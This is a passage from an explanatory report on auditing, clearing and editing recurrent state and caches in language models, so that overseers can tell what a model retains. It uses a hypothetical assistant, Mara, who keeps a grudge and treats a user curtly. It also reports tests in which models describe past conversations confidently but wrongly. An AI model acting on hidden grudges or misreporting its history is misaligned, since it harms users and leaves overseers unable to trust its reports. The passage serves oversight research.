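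To check that a restored state reaches the network, the researchers run the same continuation from that state and from zeros, then compare the scores the network gives to the possible next tokens. In one model the largest difference was exactly 0, so the state had never reached the network. When they fed the tokens one at a time, the largest difference was 12.1. They require the check to run in the same code that produces the reported results, and they run each model under the library version its code expects, because a newer version can produce fluent nonsense.

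### Clearing and editing

Starting each task with an empty cache and the usual starting state removes everything that earlier tasks left there. This follows from the update rule. The reset doesn't change the weights, a tuned starting state or saved notes, so if a curt Mara wrote "this user is rude" in her notes, the next Mara will read it. The model also loses anything useful from the earlier work and has to read it again. An operator can reduce this rereading by saving one state just after the model reads the standing instructions and restoring that copy for each task.

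Clearing only part of the state could be worse than clearing none of it. When Afendulev and colleagues kept Qwen3.5's cache and zeroed its recurrent state, the model still found 89 per cent of dictionary values but almost entirely stopped following the language instruction. A model reset like this might keep a user's private details and lose the instruction not to reveal them. Nobody tested this with safety rules, but a careful operator would clear both the cache and the recurrent state and have the model read its instructions again.

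A state can also lose an instruction without a reset, through the overwriting that Le Mercier and colleagues describe, even though the original text remains in the transcript. In their Mamba tests, a narrow band of layers had unusual activation sizes when this happened, which might serve as a warning signal.

Editing the state is more selective than clearing it, but much less certain to work. With their best method, Wang and Reid replaced one concept with another in both the residual stream and the state of Mamba-2, and the new concept was among the model's five most likely next words in 333 of 335 trials. When a question required reasoning from the new concept, models often just output the concept itself. On Mamba-3, editing only the state gave the requested answer in 16 of 90 trials, and editing both the state and the residual stream gave it in none. An overseer who edited out Mara's grudge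 might stop her mentioning it without changing how she treats the user.

### When the text is gone but the state remains

Auditing is hardest when the program has deleted the insult to Mara's brother, kept the later state, and saved no other copy of the text. No state file or seed can replace the missing text. A snapshot would prove that the kept state differs from a replayed one but wouldn't show why. A lens might find a related word, or miss it as it missed "May".

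The overseer can't rely on asking her, either. Afendulev and colleagues gave models a list such as "bed, rest, pillow, dream" and asked whether it had contained "sleep". With only the recurrent state, the 4-billion-weight Qwen3.5 wrongly said yes to 87 per cent of related words and 10 per cent of unrelated ones, but it made neither mistake with only the cache. A model whose past survives only in a recurrent state may therefore confidently describe a conversation in a way that fits its theme but gets the facts wrong.

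That leaves an operator with these choices, and the best time to make one is before deleting anything.

| Practice | What the overseer gains | Drawback | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep deleted text and the time of deletion in a restricted log | Replay recovers the state, up to rounding | The text still exists, which may defeat the purpose of deleting it | Inference from the update rule |
| Rebuild the state from the remaining text | The visible text explains the state again | Takes time, and can lower accuracy in a model trained to rely on the kept rows | Tested by Kontonis and colleagues on transformers |
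| Patch the rows around the gap | Answers close to those of a full rerun | The cache matches no transcript | Tested by Li and colleagues on transformers |
| Compare many replies from the kept state with many from a rebuilt one | Shows whether the deleted text still affects behaviour | Doesn't identify the text | Inference, untested |

Rebuilding produces the state that is easiest to audit, but if Mara had already been curt before the deletion, her curt lines would still affect the rebuilt state.
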